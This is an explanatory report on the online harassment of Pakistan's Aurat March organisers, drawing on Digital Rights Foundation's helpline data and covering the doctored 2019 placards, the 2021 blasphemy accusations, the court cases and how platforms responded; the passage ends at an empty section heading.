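# Digital Rights Foundation on the online harassment of Aurat March and feminist activists in Pakistan

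## The march, the organisation and the danger of a blasphemy accusation

Aurat March (Urdu for "women's march") is an annual women's rights demonstration held in several Pakistani cities, usually on or near International Women's Day, 8 March. The first marches took place in Lahore, Karachi and Islamabad in 2018. After each year's marches, organisers and marchers have faced online abuse, including insults, threats of rape and death, publication of their personal details, and altered pictures and videos. In 2021 the abuse also included accusations of blasphemy, an offence that can carry the death penalty in Pakistan. Much of the record of this abuse comes from Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Lahore organisation that runs a free support line for victims of online abuse.

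### The march and its opponents

Separate local collectives organise the march, and Islamabad's is called Aurat Azadi March (*azadi* means freedom). Global Voices' *Aurat March and honouring women's struggle in Pakistan* (2025) credits the annual event to a feminist collective, Hum Aurtein ("we women"), whose city chapters set their own dates. In 2025 Lahore marched on 12 February, Multan on 23 February and Islamabad on 8 March, while Karachi and Mirpurkhas planned theirs for Mother's Day in May. Lahore's date was the anniversary of a 1983 protest in which women there defied martial law to oppose a bill that would have made a woman's testimony worth half a man's.

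The march's demands are broad. For 2025, the Lahore organisers and the Women's Action Forum, a group active since 1981, published a 14-point charter covering gender-based violence, censorship and that year's amendment of the cybercrime law, among other issues. Slogans at the march addressed inheritance rights, enforced disappearances, sexual abuse and climate change.

Opponents have mostly talked about the placards. Two from 2018, "Khud khana garam kar lo" ("Heat up the food yourself") and "Mera jism, meri marzi" ("My body, my choice"), drew particular anger, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Aurat March backlash and the Continuum of misogyny*. Marchers use the second to claim bodily autonomy, but critics hear a call for sexual licence and call it obscene. Leena Ghani, an artist and activist, told Global Voices that the authorities paid the march little attention for its first two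 years and began to accuse it of spreading vulgarity after 2020. Some of the march's supporters also have doubts about the slogans. Asma Amir, a women's rights activist, said that they put off potential allies, and that YouTubers and the media dwell on them rather than on demands such as an end to child marriage because outrage draws viewers.

Opponents also allege that foreign donors pay for the march, which would make it an import rather than a movement of Pakistani women. The organisers say they take no institutional money. Religious groups object that the march's demands conflict with Islam and with the family life that Islam prescribes. This objection is the most dangerous to the marchers because insulting religion is a crime in Pakistan.

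Officials have also resisted the march. In 2025 the Lahore march could go ahead only after the Lahore High Court directed the district administration to allow it. In May 2026 the newspaper Dawn called the Sindh government's treatment of that week's march "a disgraceful assault on democratic rights".

### Digital Rights Foundation and Nighat Dad

Nighat Dad, a lawyer, founded DRF and still directs it. The organisation usually dates its work from 2013, though some accounts say it began in 2012. It trains people in digital safety, publishes research, and lobbies technology companies and the state over privacy, free speech and the online abuse of women.

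Dad also helped organise the Lahore march, so DRF's leadership both documented the abuse and belonged to the group it targeted. This gave DRF early access to material that an outside researcher might never have found. It also gave DRF a stake in how others see the march, so its account of what a post contained or how many people called is stronger evidence than its account of why the abusers acted or whether they acted together.

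The helpline grew out of DRF's training sessions. In a report on the helpline's first five years, Basit (2021) recounts that students at online safety sessions kept asking about harassment they were facing. Then, in 2016, the social media celebrity Qandeel Baloch was murdered, and feminists who defended her online were harassed. Dad won the Tulip Award, a Dutch human rights prize, that year, and DRF used the money to open the Cyber Harassment Helpline on 1 December. It now calls the service the Digital Security Helpline.

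### How the helpline works

Most complaints begin with a call to a toll-free number. Of 3,012 new cases in 2025, 2,696 came by phone, 171 through social media, 143 by email and two in person (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report*, 2026). In about one in six cases, the caller was acting for someone else.

Staff do not ask for a name at the outset. If the caller is calm enough, they ask for age, gender and city, the platform where the abuse took place, and how the caller knows the abuser. They take names, phone numbers and evidence when a case needs follow-up or a DRF lawyer takes it on. They ask for the city because it determines how far the caller would have to travel to make a formal complaint.

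Depending on the problem, staff can explain how to secure an account, recover a hacked one or preserve evidence. They can also explain the caller's legal options or point to volunteer lawyers in Ab Aur Nahin, an online directory. They offer basic counselling and refer callers who need more to other services. *Cyber Harassment Helpline Report 2023* (Basit, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) found that legal assistance alone made up 67% of the help given that year, and digital help alone 15.4%.

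One case in the five-year report arose from the march. Laiba Zainab, a journalist, posted a video about how people misread the marchers' slogans. Strangers replied with rape threats and abuse of her family, and during the attacks somebody hacked her mother's Facebook account. Zainab called the helpline, whose staff gave emotional support and recovered the account within a few days. The report mentions no action against the people who sent the threats.

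Staff can also ask platforms to take material down. When a victim's own report through the ordinary reporting buttons fails, DRF uses "escalation" channels, direct lines that some companies keep open for trusted organisations. It made 221 such requests in 2025, 133 of them to Meta's services (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp). Sarwar and colleagues give average response times of 1.6 days for TikTok, 5.4 for Facebook and 6.1 for Instagram, but some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer, and YouTube rejected a high proportion of requests. Where no channel exists, staff write to websites one at a time. Basit (2023), in *Cyber Harassment Helpline Annual Report 2022*, describes a complainant whose images had appeared on more than 500 sites, and contacting them occupied the whole team.

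The company decides in each of these cases. A channel can also disappear, as the one to X (formerly Twitter) did after May 2023.

DRF cannot investigate a crime, force a company to disclose who runs an anonymous account, seize a phone or bring charges. For that, a caller must turn to the state under the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA), which made online harassment a punishable offence. The Federal Investigation Agency's (FIA) cybercrime wing handled PECA complaints in the years of the main march cases; the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) does so now. Helpline staff explain the procedure to callers, and in some cities a DRF lawyer accompanies them to the office. The caller decides whether to proceed, a rule already set out in Digital Rights Foundation's *Cyber Harassment Helpline* (2017), a report on the first four months.

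The NCCIA has offices in 15 cities and usually wants complainants to appear in person. In 2025 DRF's helpline referred 79% of its cyber harassment cases to the agency, but only 51% came from a city with an office. A woman who is hiding the abuse from her family may find it hard to explain a trip to another city. DRF often never learns how a case ended, because staff do not call people back without permission.

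### What the caseload can and cannot measure

The helpline has published totals for the whole time it has operated. Digital Rights Foundation (2019) announced the earliest total in the table below after the helpline's first two years. The 2019 total comes from The News' *DRF helpline releases annual stats*, the 2020 total from Digital Rights Foundation's *February 2021 Newsletter* (2021) and the 2024 total from a report in Dawn.

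| Period | Complaints or cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to November 2018 | 2,302 | Digital Rights Foundation |
| 2019 | 2,023 | The News |
| 2020 | 3,298 | Digital Rights Foundation |
| 2021 | 4,441 | Basit |
| 2022 | 2,695 | Basit |
| 2023 | 2,473 | Basit and colleagues |
| 2024 | 3,171 | Dawn |
| 2025 | 3,012 | Sarwar and colleagues |

The early figures are uncertain. The monthly totals that Basit later published for 2019 add up to 1,755, well below 2,023. For the first two years, Dawn's *Women in Pakistan most vulnerable to harassment on Facebook, WhatsApp* (2019) gives 2,781 calls, of which 591 were follow-ups from existing callers. Some of the disagreement may depend on whether repeat calls about the same problem are counted.

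These numbers cover every kind of complaint, so none of the totals measures abuse related to the march. Many of the complaints are about financial fraud, hacked WhatsApp accounts or blackmail by former partners, and 855 of the 2019 complaints concerned WhatsApp hacking or phishing. The breakdowns for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 use categories such as platform, type of abuse, city, gender and occupation, but have no category for march-related abuse. The closest is occupation, which shows 46 activists among the complainants in 2025, but this includes activists for any cause, reporting any problem.

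The monthly totals do not solve this problem either. DRF wrote of a "deluge of complaints" straight after the 2018 march, but the helpline logged 83 cases that March, compared with 81 in February and 136 in January. Perhaps DRF received complaints by routes that it did not log as cases, or perhaps a few dozen felt like a deluge to a small team. In 2021 the total rose from 212 in February to 340 in March and 470 in April, around the time of the blasphemy accusations. However, Basit writes that nobody at DRF did definite research into the cause of the rise, and the numbers stayed high until September, long after the march had left the news.

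### Why an accusation of blasphemy is different

Pakistan's blasphemy laws are sections of its Penal Code that punish insults to Islam. The most serious, section 295-C, punishes insults to the Prophet Muhammad with death. It covers spoken and written words, "visible representation" and indirect insinuation, and its text does not require that the speaker meant to insult. A criminal investigation starts when the police register a First Information Report (FIR).

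The breadth of that wording matters for a street protest, where people carry banners, chant and are filmed. Anyone can claim that a slogan or drawing was an insult. The claim is hard to test in public because repeating the alleged words, even to deny them, may look like a second offence. People who defend the accused can also become targets.

People accused of blasphemy are therefore in danger from mobs as well as courts. Some people believe that a blasphemer deserves death at once, and a crowd can gather before the police can establish what anybody said. On 13 April 2017, a mob beat and shot Mashal Khan, a journalism student, to death on the campus of Abdul Wali Khan University in Mardan, in north-western Pakistan, after a rumour spread that Khan had posted blasphemous material online. No court had heard any case against Khan, and official investigators later found no evidence of blasphemy.

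Sarwar and colleagues write that false accusations on social media and messaging apps frequently contribute to mob violence against religious minorities. Few such cases reach the helpline, which logged 11 complaints of an actual or threatened blasphemy accusation in 2023 and eight in 2025. These complaints are a tiny share of the caseload, but their number is a poor measure of the risk because one accusation that spreads can put a life in danger.

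Doctored media (real recordings or photographs altered to mislead) puts the accused in an even worse position. If someone misrepresents a marcher's words with false subtitles, the marcher can complain to the cybercrime investigators under PECA. Meanwhile, an opponent who has seen only the altered clip can ask the police to register an FIR against the marcher under the Penal Code, which could lead to a death sentence.

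## 2018 and 2019: abuse of photographed marchers and the complaint to federal investigators

In a March 2018 article for Digital Rights Foundation, Hyra Basit described the abuse that followed the first marches. Complainants had told the helpline about several Facebook pages that were attacking women photographed with placards. The attackers targeted women holding the "heat up the food yourself" and "my body, my choice" placards, and used the same pictures against the organisers and Pakistani feminists in general. Some posts published marchers' personal details. Women received rape and death threats as their photographs circulated.

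The helpline's monthly totals do not show the "deluge" of complaints that Basit described. Basit's observation that this was a different kind of harassment is better supported. Many of the helpline's callers were dealing with one blackmailer or a former partner, while the marchers faced crowds of strangers.

One marcher, who had not told her family she was going, contacted DRF after her picture went viral and somebody identified her. DRF asked Facebook to remove some of the most popular pictures, according to FORUM-ASIA's *Pakistan's Women Marched for Their Rights. Then the Backlash Came* (2019), a reprint of an article by the journalist Tehreem Azeem. Azeem does not report Facebook's response.

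### The continuum argument and the "concerted campaign"

Basit argues that harassment in the street and harassment online form a continuum. Most of the retaliation for the march took place online, but it punished women for having been in the street. For many of them it was their first public procession, and Basit believes that abusing them for it amounts to pushing them out of public space. Basit adds that people already misunderstand consent in public places, and that the internet makes this worse. A woman who carries a placard accepts that passers-by will see her, but she has not agreed to become a meme that her relatives may find.

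The marcher who had kept the march from her family is good evidence for the connection, because a picture taken in the street went online and threatened to cause trouble at home. The evidence that the abuse silenced women is more mixed. Some organisers cut back their use of social media in 2019, but the march grew. The feminist website SUPWR describes an increase from a few hundred marchers to a few thousand, and Global Voices (2019) put the Karachi march alone at more than 7,000. Some women may still have stayed away because of what had happened to others, but nobody counted them.

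Basit also describes the Facebook pages as engaged in a "concerted campaign", which implies that the people running them acted together, but the article offers little support for this. Basit does not name the pages, say how many there were or date their posts. Shared administrators would be good evidence of coordination, as would the same altered picture appearing with the same caption on several pages within minutes. Several pages attacking the same two placards is much weaker evidence, because the pictures were already viral and anyone looking for an audience could have used them. DRF had to protect its callers, but it could have published a count of the pages and a timeline without identifying anyone.

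SUPWR similarly claims that the Twitter hashtags used against the march in 2019 were "largely organised rather than organic". It does not identify the accounts that started them or show how they spread.

### The complaints of 2019

According to Dawn's *Women are battling a spike in online threats after the Aurat March* (2019), the reaction to the 2019 march began with hostile comments, then moved to faked placards, to television and the legislatures, and finally to threats. Public figures joined in. Azeem describes a video in which a cleric said that if women claimed a right to their own bodies, men could claim a right to rape them. The video had more than 67,000 views on YouTube.

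*Complaint launched against 22 social media accounts for threatening #AuratMarch participants* (Raza, 2019) lists complaints supplied by Shmyla Khan, who managed the helpline. One woman reported abusive comments on Facebook and memes made from her poster. Another complaint was about a picture taken from a private account and posted on Facebook as a meme, with comments that apparently identified the people in it. A third was about a stolen image on Twitter. In the fourth, somebody uploaded what the helpline called a "harmless picture" of a marcher, which caused "extreme problems at her home" and led to death threats.

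The fifth complaint was about a television channel that had shown a marcher's face without her consent while presenters criticised her poster. DRF's direct contacts with social media companies could not help with a complaint against a broadcaster.

The number of women who complained is unclear. Khan's list has five entries, and Azeem reports that five women besides Nighat Dad contacted DRF about rape and death threats. These may not be the same five, since only one entry on Khan's list mentions a death threat. Global Voices (2019) reported "a high number of calls" from marchers about threats of sexual violence, death and acid attacks in its weekly Netizen Report, but gave no figure.

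Other women described their experiences to reporters or on social media. A 16-year-old who had supported the march on Instagram told Dawn that a group of boys had set up a chat to abuse her. They shared her account details and pictures, talked about giving out her phone number, hinted at rape and told her to kill herself. When she posted the messages publicly, they targeted her parents. This is one of the few cases from 2019 with direct evidence of coordinated abuse, and it involved a handful of boys rather than a network of political pages.

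Dad had been photographed with two other women and a poster that read "Divorced and happy". Critics accused her of encouraging women to leave their families, and she told Dawn that she also received rape threats and unsolicited pictures of genitals.

By the end of 2019, the abuse no longer depended on pictures of marchers. The Express Tribune's *The Aurat March 2020 poster that led to rape threats* (2019) reported that the organisers' November post calling for volunteers for the next march drew thousands of comments, most of them vile and sexist.

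### Rewritten placards

*Networked struggles*, a commentary in a peer-reviewed journal, identifies placards as the main target of the backlash against the march. Placards are also easy to fake with ordinary photo-editing software. A forger covers the writing on a placard in a real photograph and adds new words or a drawing. The rest of the photograph is genuine, so a viewer who recognises the woman or the event has some reason to trust the altered placard too.

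In March 2019 an academic posted two versions of a photograph of a friend side by side on Twitter. In the original, the friend's placard asked "have you learnt how to warm food?", a reference to the previous year's famous slogan. In the altered version, which still showed her face, the placard read "insert with love" and carried a drawing of a penis.

A journalist whose poster also became a meme told Dawn that she had not minded until people began to edit it. Mockery of a slogan is at least about words the marcher chose, but when someone changes them, she has to answer for a statement she never made, and her denial reaches only some of the people who saw the fake.

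A side-by-side comparison can expose a forged picture if somebody has the original, but it does not remove the fake. Raza found that the altered pictures kept circulating while users tried to warn others about them. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, later found that doctored posters from earlier marches were being used against a new one. In one set of pictures, a television presenter's wife appeared to hold slogans about nudity and about sitting with her legs apart. In the original, she held blank sheets of paper. One of the added posters was a real one that another marcher had carried in 2019.

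SUPWR's account of 2018 describes many of the altered placards as obviously fake. They may have fooled fewer people as a result, but even a crude fake can humiliate the woman in it. Genuine placards also caused a lot of anger, so forgery alone doesn't explain the backlash. Opponents applied to police stations around the country for FIRs against the 2019 march, alleging obscenity and immorality, and blasphemy became the main charge only later.

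### Reports to Twitter and Facebook

Marchers and their supporters reported many of the threats to Twitter. On 11 March 2019 the writer Bina Shah tweeted that several users had reported dozens of accounts for threatening violence, and that Twitter had replied that the threats did not violate its standards. The next day Dad posted a rape threat she had received and complained that Twitter was taking no action against "hundreds of accounts".

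Dad said that Twitter had suspended one threatening account, according to Dawn's *Aurat March organisers receive online death threats* (2019). No list of the reported tweets is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports Twitter rejected or whether its moderators misread threats in Urdu. But the complaints show that several users, reporting separately, came to believe that Twitter's rules allowed a threat of rape.

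DRF used its direct line to Facebook to report altered photographs. Dad told Dawn in mid-March that staff were asking the company to take them down. The pictures were also circulating on WhatsApp, where removal from Facebook would not affect copies people had already saved and forwarded. None of the reports from that month include Facebook's response.

### The complaint about 22 accounts

Dad told Dawn that the women who approached DRF did not want to go to the FIA. DRF therefore planned a collective complaint, and Dad invited women to send her screenshots of and links to threats and hate speech. The complaint could show investigators many threats at once, without each woman having to start her own case.

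Reports about the complaint are not fully consistent. On 17 March Dawn reported that the organisers were still looking into filing one. On 18 March Dad tweeted that a complaint covering dozens of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube accounts was now with the FIA. According to the tweet, the agency's director general had ordered an immediate inquiry, and "we" had already identified a few of the people behind the accounts. On 19 March, however, Dawn quoted an official of the FIA's cybercrime wing as saying that the wing had received no complaints from women about the backlash.

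Dawn may have spoken to the official before the collective complaint was filed, since Dad still describes it as a plan in the same article. But Dad also says she had filed her own complaint about a rape threat, and the timing of the collective complaint does not explain why the official did not know about hers.

On 22 March, Raza gave the figure of at least 22 accounts. Raza, citing Khan, attributed the complaint to the march's organisers, whereas Dad had told Dawn that DRF would submit it. Dad belonged to both groups, so both could easily have meant the same document. DRF clearly helped to gather the evidence, but its name may not have been on the complaint.

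Dad's tweet is the only evidence that the FIA opened an inquiry. Neither DRF nor the press appears to have reported an outcome, such as an arrest, a charge or a decision to close the case. The newsletter covering that month, Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF released its report on 'Female journalists in new media'* (2019), has an item about employees who joined the Lahore march "on an individual level" but does not mention the abuse or the complaint.

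The agency had few people for such work. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the cybercrime wing had 500 staff in October 2020, 400 of whom had joined that year, which suggests a staff of about 100 when the marchers complained. Women also had reason to doubt that investigators would take them seriously. In 2017 DRF had complained about a Facebook account that repeatedly posted derogatory memes of Dad. When DRF asked about progress, the FIA replied, "A public figure such as yourself must get these threats regularly, no?"

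### "Fostering Open Spaces in Pakistan"

In April 2019 DRF published *Fostering Open Spaces in Pakistan*, a study by Ramsha Jahangir of 60 women who worked as journalists, as activists or in similar roles. *Women fighting for rights face most abuse online* (Mir, 2019) gives the fullest account of its results. It reports that 55% of respondents had faced online abuse or harassment, 91% found online abuse gendered and personal, and 85% said it came mostly from apparently fake accounts. When asked about the FIA, 61.7% expressed a "complete lack of trust", and another 26.7% said they would report abuse to the agency but did not expect it to pursue the complaint efficiently. Only 14.2% had ever contacted it.

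The sample behind the 55% figure was not random. Dawn describes the participants as women who had witnessed online abuse or been affected by it. Women with no such experience had little chance of being included, so the figure is not an estimate of how many Pakistani women, or even women activists, face abuse. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

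Some of the percentages may also refer to smaller groups. No whole number out of 60 rounds to 91%, but if 55% of the 60 women had faced abuse, that is 33 women, and 30 of 33 is 91%. The 14.2% who had contacted the FIA cannot be a share of all 60 either, since eight women would be 13.3% and nine would be 15%. Perhaps some respondents skipped the question.

The finding about fake accounts reflects what the women believed, since they could not see who controlled the accounts. One journalist described receiving 13 to 18 abusive messages a day, all from fake accounts, and a lawyer said that after one account attacked, dozens of similar ones joined in. Both descriptions are consistent with either coordination or many individuals hiding their names and copying each other.

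The study also does not measure the backlash of 2019, because the survey probably came before that year's march. The News International's *72pc women have no awareness about cyber crime laws dealing with harassment* describes an earlier seminar where DRF presented the 85% figure as a preliminary result. The official figures presented there ran only to December 2018. Still, when DRF released the study, Dad said that abuse had led women to censor themselves or give up activism, "especially with the Aurat March backlash", according to The News International's *Women feel online abuse limits their freedom of expression*.

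The study is more useful for understanding why women did not complain. Its participants were women who might need the FIA, and most did not trust it. Marchers had told Dad something similar a month earlier, although women in contact with DRF may have been unusually critical of the agency. At the seminar, DRF's Seerat Khan said that women often ignored abuse because they expected no help from the state and feared that legal action would make things worse.

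DRF recommended training FIA staff, making the agency more accountable for how it handled cases, and amending PECA to cover trolling and mass harassment. Two-thirds of the respondents, however, opposed regulation of online spaces. The amendments also carried a risk for the women they were meant to protect. A year later, *Pakistani Women Said #MeToo — Now They're Getting Sued* (Siddiqui, 2020) reported that PECA was already being used against women who protested.

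## 2021: a doctored video and accusations of blasphemy

In 2020, religious groups and habitual litigants asked courts around the country to ban the march, and Maulana Fazlur Rehman, the leader of a religious party, urged supporters to "stop" it by any means, according to Dawn's *The March of Disinformation* (2021). The Islamabad High Court dismissed one petition on 6 March. Its chief justice said the organisers were demanding rights that Islam already grants, according to The Express Tribune's *IHC rejects petition seeking ban on Aurat March* (2020).

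Two days later, counter-protesters threw stones at the Islamabad march. Dawn attributes the attack to students of Jamia Hafsa, a seminary attached to the city's Red Mosque. The government had allowed both groups to gather in the same place, and the police did little to intervene, according to New Lines Magazine's *Pakistan's Aurat March and its Unrelenting Feminists*. Tooba Syed, one of the Islamabad organisers, worried that the violence would keep young women away.

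### From hashtags to a Taliban threat

In 2021, the hostility began online before the marches. According to SUPWR, opponents hijacked the organisers' hashtag, #AuratAzadiMarch2021, which trended on 23 February, and by 7 March #ForeignFundedAuratMarch was trending in Pakistan. Videos from Jamia Hafsa on 7 March also contained threats against the organisers.

Thousands of people marched on 8 March. The next day, three new hashtags spread: #AuratMarchLhr_295c, #Anti_IslamAgenda and #Homosexuality. The first tied the Lahore march to section 295-C. The third drew on a clip of the actress Mehar Bano saying there was nothing wrong with two men loving each other. People shared it as footage of the 2021 Karachi march, but it was from 2020, according to The Express Tribune's *A flag, two viral videos and Pakistan's Aurat March*.

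The doctored Karachi video also appeared on 9 March. Well-known journalists had taken it up by 11 March, when the organisers released the original footage. On 12 March #HangAuratMarchers trended on Twitter, and the Pakistani Taliban, a banned armed group, accused the organisers of blasphemy and obscenity, according to JURIST's *Pakistan Taliban accuses International Women's Day organizers of blasphemy, obscenity* (2021). End Blasphemy Laws' *Pakistan* (2021) quotes the group's warning to the organisers to mend their ways because "there are still many young Muslims here who know how to protect Islam". Amnesty International later recorded that armed groups had sent the march threatening letters.

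Many organisers went into hiding, according to VICE. Farieha Aziz, a co-founder of the Pakistani digital rights group Bolo Bhi, told VICE that opponents had never before used false allegations of blasphemy against the march.

### The Karachi chant

In the Karachi video, women chant for freedom from a series of people. Each line names someone who "should also listen" and ends with the word "freedom". In the doctored version, Urdu subtitles changed several of the names. AFP's fact-checkers compared 30 seconds of it with the organisers' footage, and the Indian site BOOM republished their findings.

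| Word in the false subtitles | Word the women chanted | Whom they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal, a revered poet | Ismail | Imran Ismail, governor of Sindh |
| Allah | Mullah | Muslim clerics |
| Auliya (saints) | Orya | Orya Maqbool Jan, columnist and television presenter |
| Rasool (the Prophet) | Ansar | Ansar Abbasi, newspaper journalist |

Most of the false words in the subtitles sound similar to the real ones, and one name, Imran, is the same in both. A viewer who read "Allah" while hearing an indistinct "Mullah" could easily believe the subtitle.

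AFP got the original video from the organisers, who had an interest in the outcome, but independent sources support their version. Soch Fact Check staff were at the Karachi march and heard the chants addressed to politicians, clerics and the two journalists. The Express Tribune had shown the original footage in its live coverage. Jan, who did not support the march, confirmed in a television interview that the chant was addressed to him.

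Accounts differ on how the video was altered. AFP describes false subtitles and mentions no change to the sound. According to Dawn's *Video doctored to defame marchers, say organisers* (2021), the organisers said that someone had also deleted the "M" from "Mullah". "Saima", an organiser who used a false name for safety, told Mariya Karimjee of the news site Rest of World that the editor had lowered the voices and turned up a drum, which made the words hard to follow. The Express Tribune reports that the forger added blasphemous chants to the footage.

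Some of these accounts may describe the same edit, since a loud drum could drown out a consonant and make a listener think it had been cut. More than one version may also have circulated. Comparing the two soundtracks could settle the matter, but none of these accounts includes a comparison.

None of them mentions AI either. Adding subtitles, changing the volume and deleting a consonant require only ordinary editing software. The clip is therefore doctored media, like the rewritten placards of 2019, and there is no basis for calling it a deepfake.

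### The flag and the blanket

The other two claims required no editing. At the Islamabad march, members of the Women Democratic Front, a socialist feminist organisation founded in 2018, raised their red, white and purple flag. On 9 March Jan told Neo News viewers that it was the French flag. Jan argued that France had condoned blasphemy, so raising its flag was close to blasphemy too. Soch Fact Check found that an information official of the governing party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), repeated the claim on Twitter to some 70,000 followers.

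The mistake about the flag's colours was especially dangerous because Tehreek-e-Labbaik Pakistan, a far-right religious party, was then campaigning to expel the French ambassador over alleged blasphemy. The claim also revived the old accusation that the march took foreign money. According to *Pakistan* (2021), a statement by the Coalition For Women In Journalism (CFWIJ), Jan presented the flag as proof that France funded the march.

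The Front replied on 10 March with a description of its flag and a video of members raising it, which AFP matched to the images in the false posts. The claim that the flag was French persisted, although anyone could easily have checked that the French flag is blue, white and red. Even a Global Voices article sympathetic to the marchers refers to pictures "showing a French flag".

In Lahore, the accusation was about a blanket on which people at the march's public meetings write about sexual abuse they have experienced. One person began "I was 9, he was 50" and added that the man's voice could still be heard giving the call to prayer. The organisers explained that the writer was describing abuse by a religious teacher.

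Opponents said that the entry insulted the Prophet Muhammad. According to the Coalition, they took it as ridicule of an event in Islamic history, apparently the Prophet's marriage to Aisha, whom a court petition against the march later named. But the entry names nobody, and its last line describes a man who is still alive. Rizvan Saeed, a researcher tracking online activity against the march, told Dawn that when the picture first circulated, hostile accounts asked their followers to suggest ways of interpreting it as an attack on Islam.

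### How journalists spread the claims and what they said afterwards

Saima first saw the Karachi video when it had 10 views. She reported it to Twitter and began trying to circulate the real footage. People with far larger audiences than the organisers then shared the false version. Soch Fact Check lists several of them, including the PTI official who had also spread the flag claim. Abbasi, an editor at The News with 1.8 million followers, also drew attention to the accusations.

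Ovais Mangalwala, a television presenter, deleted his post on 11 March. He wrote that "some friends" had mentioned the subtitles were wrong. Dawn Images' *Aurat March organisers, supporters demand apology over doctored and misleading video* (2021) counts this as an apology. The Coalition's statement says in one place that he apologised and in another that he did not. The tweet that the Coalition reproduces contains no apology.

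Abbasi denied sharing anything fake. He said he had only asked the government to investigate material that was already spreading, and he repeated his view that the march should be banned. But Global Voices says he retweeted the video. Even a call for an investigation alone would have brought the accusation to a very large audience before anyone had checked it. Jan did not apologise for the claim about the flag.

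In a petition, women journalists called for those who had spread the false claims to retract them and apologise publicly, and for broadcasters to stop inviting people with a history of disinformation. More than 260 people had signed it by 12 March. The lawyer Jibran Nasir noted that several accounts had removed the video after others showed it was false, but many refused.

### Was the campaign coordinated?

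Saeed is the main source for the claim that opponents prepared the campaign in advance. He told Dawn that a previously unknown "troll farm", created in November 2020, had started the hashtag about foreign funding. He told VICE that "troll gangs" had come together about three months before the march to spread hashtags against it and create a false story about the protesters. The dates are close enough that he may have meant the same group in both interviews.

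This is better evidence than anyone offered for the "concerted campaign" of 2018, because Saeed was watching the accounts and could say roughly when they became active. But it depends on one researcher's description, and neither article lists accounts or posting times that others could check. Saeed also linked the November group to a hashtag about money, which trended before the march, so his description does not show that the same people made the Karachi video.

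Karimjee writes that the campaign that spread the false material on Twitter "appears to be coordinated", but that it is unclear where the fake videos came from. CIVICUS Monitor's *Attacks on Aurat March, minorities and critics highlight shrinking space for dissent* (2021) attributes the video to anonymous social media users. Amnesty International blames "non-state actors" but doesn't explain how it ruled out the state.

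The evidence best supports the view that some opponents organised hashtags in advance and, after the march, worked together openly to find blasphemy in the blanket. Others, including journalists who already disliked the march, needed no instructions to share what they saw. The video's maker could have belonged to the organised group or acted alone. Saima's early sighting suggests that investigators could have traced the upload soon after it appeared, and a minister asked them to do so.

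### The court cases

Police in Islamabad, where most of the accused organisers had marched, refused to open a case because the allegations rested on fake social media posts, according to Arab News' *Pakistani judge orders blasphemy probe against organizers of Women's Day march* (2021). Religious groups blocked roads in the capital to demand a case, and the administration promised them action against the organisers within two days. Lawyers elsewhere then turned to section 22-A of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allows a judge to order the police to register an FIR when they have refused.

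In Peshawar, five lawyers alleged that participants in the Islamabad march had insulted the Prophet and Aisha and displayed obscene posters. The lawyers had not attended the march. Dawn's *Peshawar court orders registration of FIR against Aurat March Islamabad organisers* (2021) reported that they said they had watched the material on the premises of the Peshawar court. The judge ruled that their petition described an offence and that the police had to register it as the petitioners had stated it. The Dawn report, published on 26 March, dates the order to 25 March, but later reports give 24 or 26 March.

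On 27 March a Karachi judge made a more cautious order on another lawyer's application. Dawn reported that the judge told the police to take the lawyer's statement and register an FIR only if it disclosed an offence. The press does not appear to have reported what the police decided.

The Peshawar police hesitated, and the petitioners accused them of contempt. On 15 April the police registered the FIR under section 295-C and section 295-A, which covers deliberate outrage to religious feelings, but made no immediate arrests. Al Jazeera's *Pakistan police file 'blasphemy' case against feminist marchers* reports that the organisers replied that the incidents in the complaint had not taken place at the Islamabad march. The disputed chant was from Karachi and the blanket from Lahore.

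A Lahore judge had reached the opposite conclusion the day before. Khalid Mehmood, a private citizen, had sought a case against Syed, the activist Marvi Sirmed and more than 200 unidentified marchers. Judge Hafiz Rizwan Aziz noted that Mehmood had not attended the march, had taken his information from social media and had submitted doctored pictures (Nadeem, 2021, *Peshawar Police file Charges Against Aurat March Organisers*). The poster in the complaint named no holy person. The judge warned that "every speech has a potential to be twisted" and also held that a Lahore court had no jurisdiction over an event in Islamabad.

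The rulings differed largely because the Peshawar judge asked whether the alleged words would be an offence, while Aziz also asked whether there was any reason to believe that anyone had said them.

The outcome of the Peshawar case is unclear. After registering the FIR, the police set up a committee to decide whether they could investigate an event in another city. On 16 June the Peshawar High Court rejected a petition by the activist Nasreen Azhar and others against the original order. According to Dawn's *Plea against order to book Aurat March organisers set aside* (2021), the judges said there was nothing to challenge because the police had neither registered an FIR nor acted against any organiser.

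This contradicts reports from April that a police officer had given the lower court a copy of the FIR. The police may have dropped it by June, or the high court may have been describing the situation when the activists first filed their petition. The press does not appear to have reported an arrest or a trial. The ruling was little comfort to the organisers because the judges also said that the marchers had "crossed all limits".

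### Platforms and ministers

Bolo Bhi asked Twitter to remove the doctored videos. Usama Khilji, another co-founder, told VICE that Twitter responded to some of the requests, but only after the damage had been done. He wanted the company to employ more people who knew local languages. A moderator who didn't know Urdu could not have compared the subtitles with the chant.

The organisers also identified hundreds of YouTube channels that repeated false claims about the march. According to SUPWR, they reported the most flagrant videos, but YouTube found that none broke its rules. SUPWR does not list the videos, so it is unclear whether YouTube misapplied its rules or the rules did not cover such falsehoods. On 29 March the Lahore organisers began collecting signatures for a statement to technology companies. In it, they said the companies' inaction had put marchers' lives at risk.

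Ministers were divided. Fawad Chaudhry, the science minister, tweeted on 11 March that whoever edited the video had committed a grave offence and that the FIA should trace it to its source. Noorul Haq Qadri, the religious affairs minister, said the authorities would expose and prosecute people who had used false material to vilify the march. But Dawn reports that he also promised to investigate the allegations of blasphemy, which fact-checkers had already disproved.

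The organisers wrote an open letter asking Imran Khan, then prime minister, for protection. Two days later, in a televised question-and-answer session, he linked rape to "vulgarity", a charge opponents also made against the march. He did not comment on the threats. CIVICUS Monitor reported on 2 April that nobody had been held to account for the threats or the false material.

### What DRF did in 2021

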